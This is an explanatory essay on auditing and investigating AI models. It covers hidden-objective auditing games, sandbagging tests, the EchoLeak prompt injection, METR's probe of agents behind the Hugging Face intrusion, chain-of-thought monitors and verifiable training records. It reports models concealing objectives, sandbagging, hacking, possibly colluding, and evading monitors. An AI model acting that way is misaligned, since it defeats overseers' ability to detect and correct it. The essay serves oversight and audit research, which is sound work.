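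To check why the agent deleted the files, investigators would have to run the same version of the model on the same task many times, with and without a warning that the folders were junctions. If the warning stopped the deletions, the maker's explanation would look more likely. To check the claim about training, they would need the training tasks and rewards, because even weeks of questioning the finished model might not reveal that one of those tasks had rewarded a fast clean-up.

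### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment on how much access an audit needs. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams didn't know the objective or how Marks's group had trained the model.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks's group trained the model on invented documents describing errors in these programs, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It learned to do whatever the documents described as scoring well, including things its training had never rewarded. For example, it recommended bottled water too often.

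Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access helps, but only one team had restricted access, so the difference could partly reflect skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the errors. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such explicit evidence.

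Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time and often fixated on its first idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

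Auditing is easier when the model doesn't hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on five models. Anthropic had trained three of them to sabotage the company, but not to conceal what they were doing. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

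### The argument over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can see only inputs and outputs will miss too much. One reason is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token messages, so a model that misbehaves only after one unusual phrase could pass every test an auditor has time to run. An auditor with white-box access can search far more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input or to the activations would push the model towards bad behaviour. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous skill that the maker tried to remove comes back.

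A black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If the system refuses a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter in front of it blocked the message. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter. Makers who know what the tests are can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

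Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Black-box tests can produce many conversations in which the model doesn't do this. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could check whether a classifier can predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't using that information. This would be stronger evidence than the conversations, though a better classifier might still detect the user's politics.

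"Outside-the-box" access means access to training data, code, documentation and the maker's own test results. Auditors need these to check claims about training, and can also use them to decide what to test for. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers all came from one country, an auditor might test the model for biases common there.

Makers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can do nearly everything white-box access allows without having a copy of the model. The auditor writes the code for an analysis, perhaps trying it first on a mock model, and the maker runs it on its own servers. Auditors who need more freedom can work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Remote access is still difficult to design, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights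 through a series of requests that look harmless.

Some people see more value in black-box audits. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more moderately that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model and tests the actual system rather than a description of it. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong now that models often suspect they are being tested.

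The best experimental support for black-box methods comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

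Tools that read or changed the activations did less well. They helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but made results slightly worse for models trained more robustly against confessing. The investigator often had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. For instance, when an internal feature about programming competitions pointed to one model's cheating on coding tests, the investigator asked that model general questions about puzzles.

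This challenges the claim that deeper access improves audits, but it doesn't show that a customer's access is enough. Many commercial services don't let customers remove the chat format or write the beginning of the model's answer, so an outside auditor might need special permission even for these "black-box" tools. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the internals. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

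Ten guesses are fine for someone looking for leads, but an auditor settling a dispute must also avoid false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the other three odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

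The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. The probes did better than the black-box methods but also reacted to the odd habits. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger and helped the auditors find the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved innocent models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

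A test with one team of auditors and a handful of models can't show how often audits fail in general. It was also deliberately harsh, because the opposing team built the models to fool the auditors, as a dishonest maker might. Still, it is a reason to doubt any report that clears a model merely because the auditors had white-box access. Training the model was the most useful method Taylor and colleagues tried, and few outsiders are allowed to do that.

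### What investigators ask for after an incident

An investigator looking into one incident has a narrower task than someone searching a model for unknown faults, but needs records of that run. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's e-mail. An attacker could make Copilot reveal private data by sending the user a message with hidden instructions, even if the user clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

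Outsiders still can't tell exactly what went wrong. Copilot's model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have identified them as an attacker's and followed them anyway. The software around the model also failed to filter out the message or the leaked data. To find out what happened and judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

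Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every incident report from what a maker should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report could identify the model version and include a redacted log. The maker would keep the complete log, details of how it trained the model, the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, and anything else an investigator needs to rerun the agent. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when the maker has agreed with a customer to store no data.

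METR asks for more than this because it wants to trace misconduct back to training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its July 2026 proposal. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

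### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR soon had a chance to compare this proposal with what a company would allow, when two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Access METR wants | Access it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack |
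| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data, and ideally retraining without parts of it | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The access was best for establishing what the agents did, and it also gave METR a good view of their written reasoning. It was much worse for testing why they did it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the intrusion, and that even its own researchers could no longer use it. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could rerun the agents and, for example, tell them clearly that no one would check their transcripts, to see whether they still attacked.

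METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested one of them, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misconduct, and METR found that the test's impossible tasks had. The list did not include how OpenAI's training had contributed, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was also out of scope.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general account of the scope and terms. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

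METR dealt with this by stating at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

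METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models, which did most of the reading. OpenAI also raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. These terms were generous, and the investigation depended on them. Without the credit and the higher limit, METR could have had the same transcripts but no practical way to read them.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95 per cent of the activity and relied on one of the implicated models to analyse the rest. The commenter wrote that this method would fail if the models were scheming together. The objection is fair, and METR says it couldn't rule out deception by its analysts. The commenter also suspected a cover-up, but OpenAI twice invited the team back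 after it had pointed out problems with the data, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

### Restrictions on the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has faced a similar restriction on its tools. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process raw chains of thought, which would help keep the text away from competitors that might use it for distillation. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

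One of the institute's tests suggests why an auditor would want a choice of models. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full chain of thought. Nobody has explained the rise, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of runs. The institute warns that models from one family may miss the same problems, so a reviewer might accept a bad justification that a model from another company would flag. Exame adds that in other experiments, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems.

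The institute has also had no access at all to some models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, according to a Politico report that ITPro cites, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

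The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the companies were cooperating to some extent. But an evaluator that depends on an invitation can lose its access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Even a willing company can't guarantee access if a government can stop it from sharing a model abroad.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company and can follow a model's development. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak to staff. This would provide much of what METR lacked at OpenAI. An evaluator already there when an incident happened could also ask for records before anyone deleted them.

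Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such business could lose far more than its audit fee if it published something damaging.

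Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but in the United States those accountants must follow common standards, and the law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues recommend similar rules for AI auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for embedded evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

Anthropic is also giving a METR team employee-like access and says it is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's earlier assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text. The assessment covered whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that the assessment did not cover whether the model behaves as intended. Without that statement, a customer might have read the summary as a general verdict on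 safety.

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and several other large companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so auditors can't use it to force a company to hand over a transcript. As Tom's Guide points out, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. An auditor with a legal right to choose the questions would be in a much stronger position, even with less access than an employee.

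### Training records that outsiders can check later

A maker can let outsiders check its training later without publishing the data or the weights. The method uses the hashes and Merkle trees that protect action logs. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version, in which the maker signs the root of a tree covering the training data and the order in which the model saw it. *SciCheck* (2026) adds a random check of the computation:

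1. The maker divides the training run into segments, each covering a fixed number of updates to the weights. For each one, it saves the weights and other settings at the start, a list of the data used, and the weights at the end.
2. It combines the hashes of these records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. This commits it to the records without revealing them.
3. A random number that didn't exist when the maker published the root then determines which segments the inspector opens.
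4. The inspector checks each of these segments against the root, repeats its training from the saved starting point, and compares the result with the recorded end.

If a share *f* of the segments is false, and the inspector opens *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With *f* = 0.01, the inspector needs 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The number barely depends on the length of the run. For a run of 10,000 segments, 299 checks would repeat about 3 per cent of the training, and for a run of a million, about 0.03 per cent.

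The calculation assumes that the maker can't predict or influence which segments are checked, and that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check worked only half the time, the inspector would need about 600 checks. The calculation also assumes that at least 1 per cent of the segments are false. A maker that falsified a single segment in 100,000 would have a 99.7 per cent chance of going undetected in 299 checks. The method is much better at detecting a largely invented record than a single small but important change.

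Repeating a segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers can round and add numbers in slightly different ways. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far the repeated result is from the recorded one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The inspector has to allow some difference, so a maker might be able to hide a small change within it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a fingerprint of the weights that, unlike an ordinary hash, a later inspector can compare by distance. It also checks that the training settings at the end of one step match those at the start of the next, which makes it harder to join pieces of different runs.

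Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies this kind of sampling to rules on large training runs. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only the training between selected pairs of saved weights. Shavit also considers the harder problem of a maker constructing a false record that leads to the same final weights but hides how it really trained the model. Such a record might pass every sampled check. One safeguard is to confirm that the starting weights look random, since a maker could otherwise begin the false record from a model it had already partly trained.

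Another safeguard is to collect evidence from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip could occasionally save and sign a snapshot of its part of the weights, or a hash of that snapshot. Inspectors could then check whether the maker's record accounts for what the chips were doing. The paper estimates that this is one to five years away. It also proposes repeating segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, so that a maker or a country could prove how it trained a model without handing the model to a rival.

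These methods could help outsiders check OpenAI's view that direct grading did not make Astra's chain of thought easier to control. If OpenAI had committed to its training records, including everything the graders saw, an inspector could open a random sample and look for such grading. If the grading affected 0.1 per cent of the segments, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. This kind of training is also harder to repeat. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the maker would have to save those attempts and the results its tools returned.

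Storage is another difficulty. *SciCheck* reduces it by drawing the sample after each epoch, one full pass through the training data, and letting the scientist delete the segments that weren't drawn. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so their makers would have to draw samples more often to save much space. Deletion also limits later investigations, because an inspector who discovers a year afterwards that a particular week of training matters can't examine it if only the hashes remain.

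The maker also has to publish the hashes before it knows which claims people will dispute. If OpenAI today published a hash of the main model from the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators could later confirm that nobody had altered the stored weights since then, but they would still have to trust OpenAI that those were the weights that ran in July.
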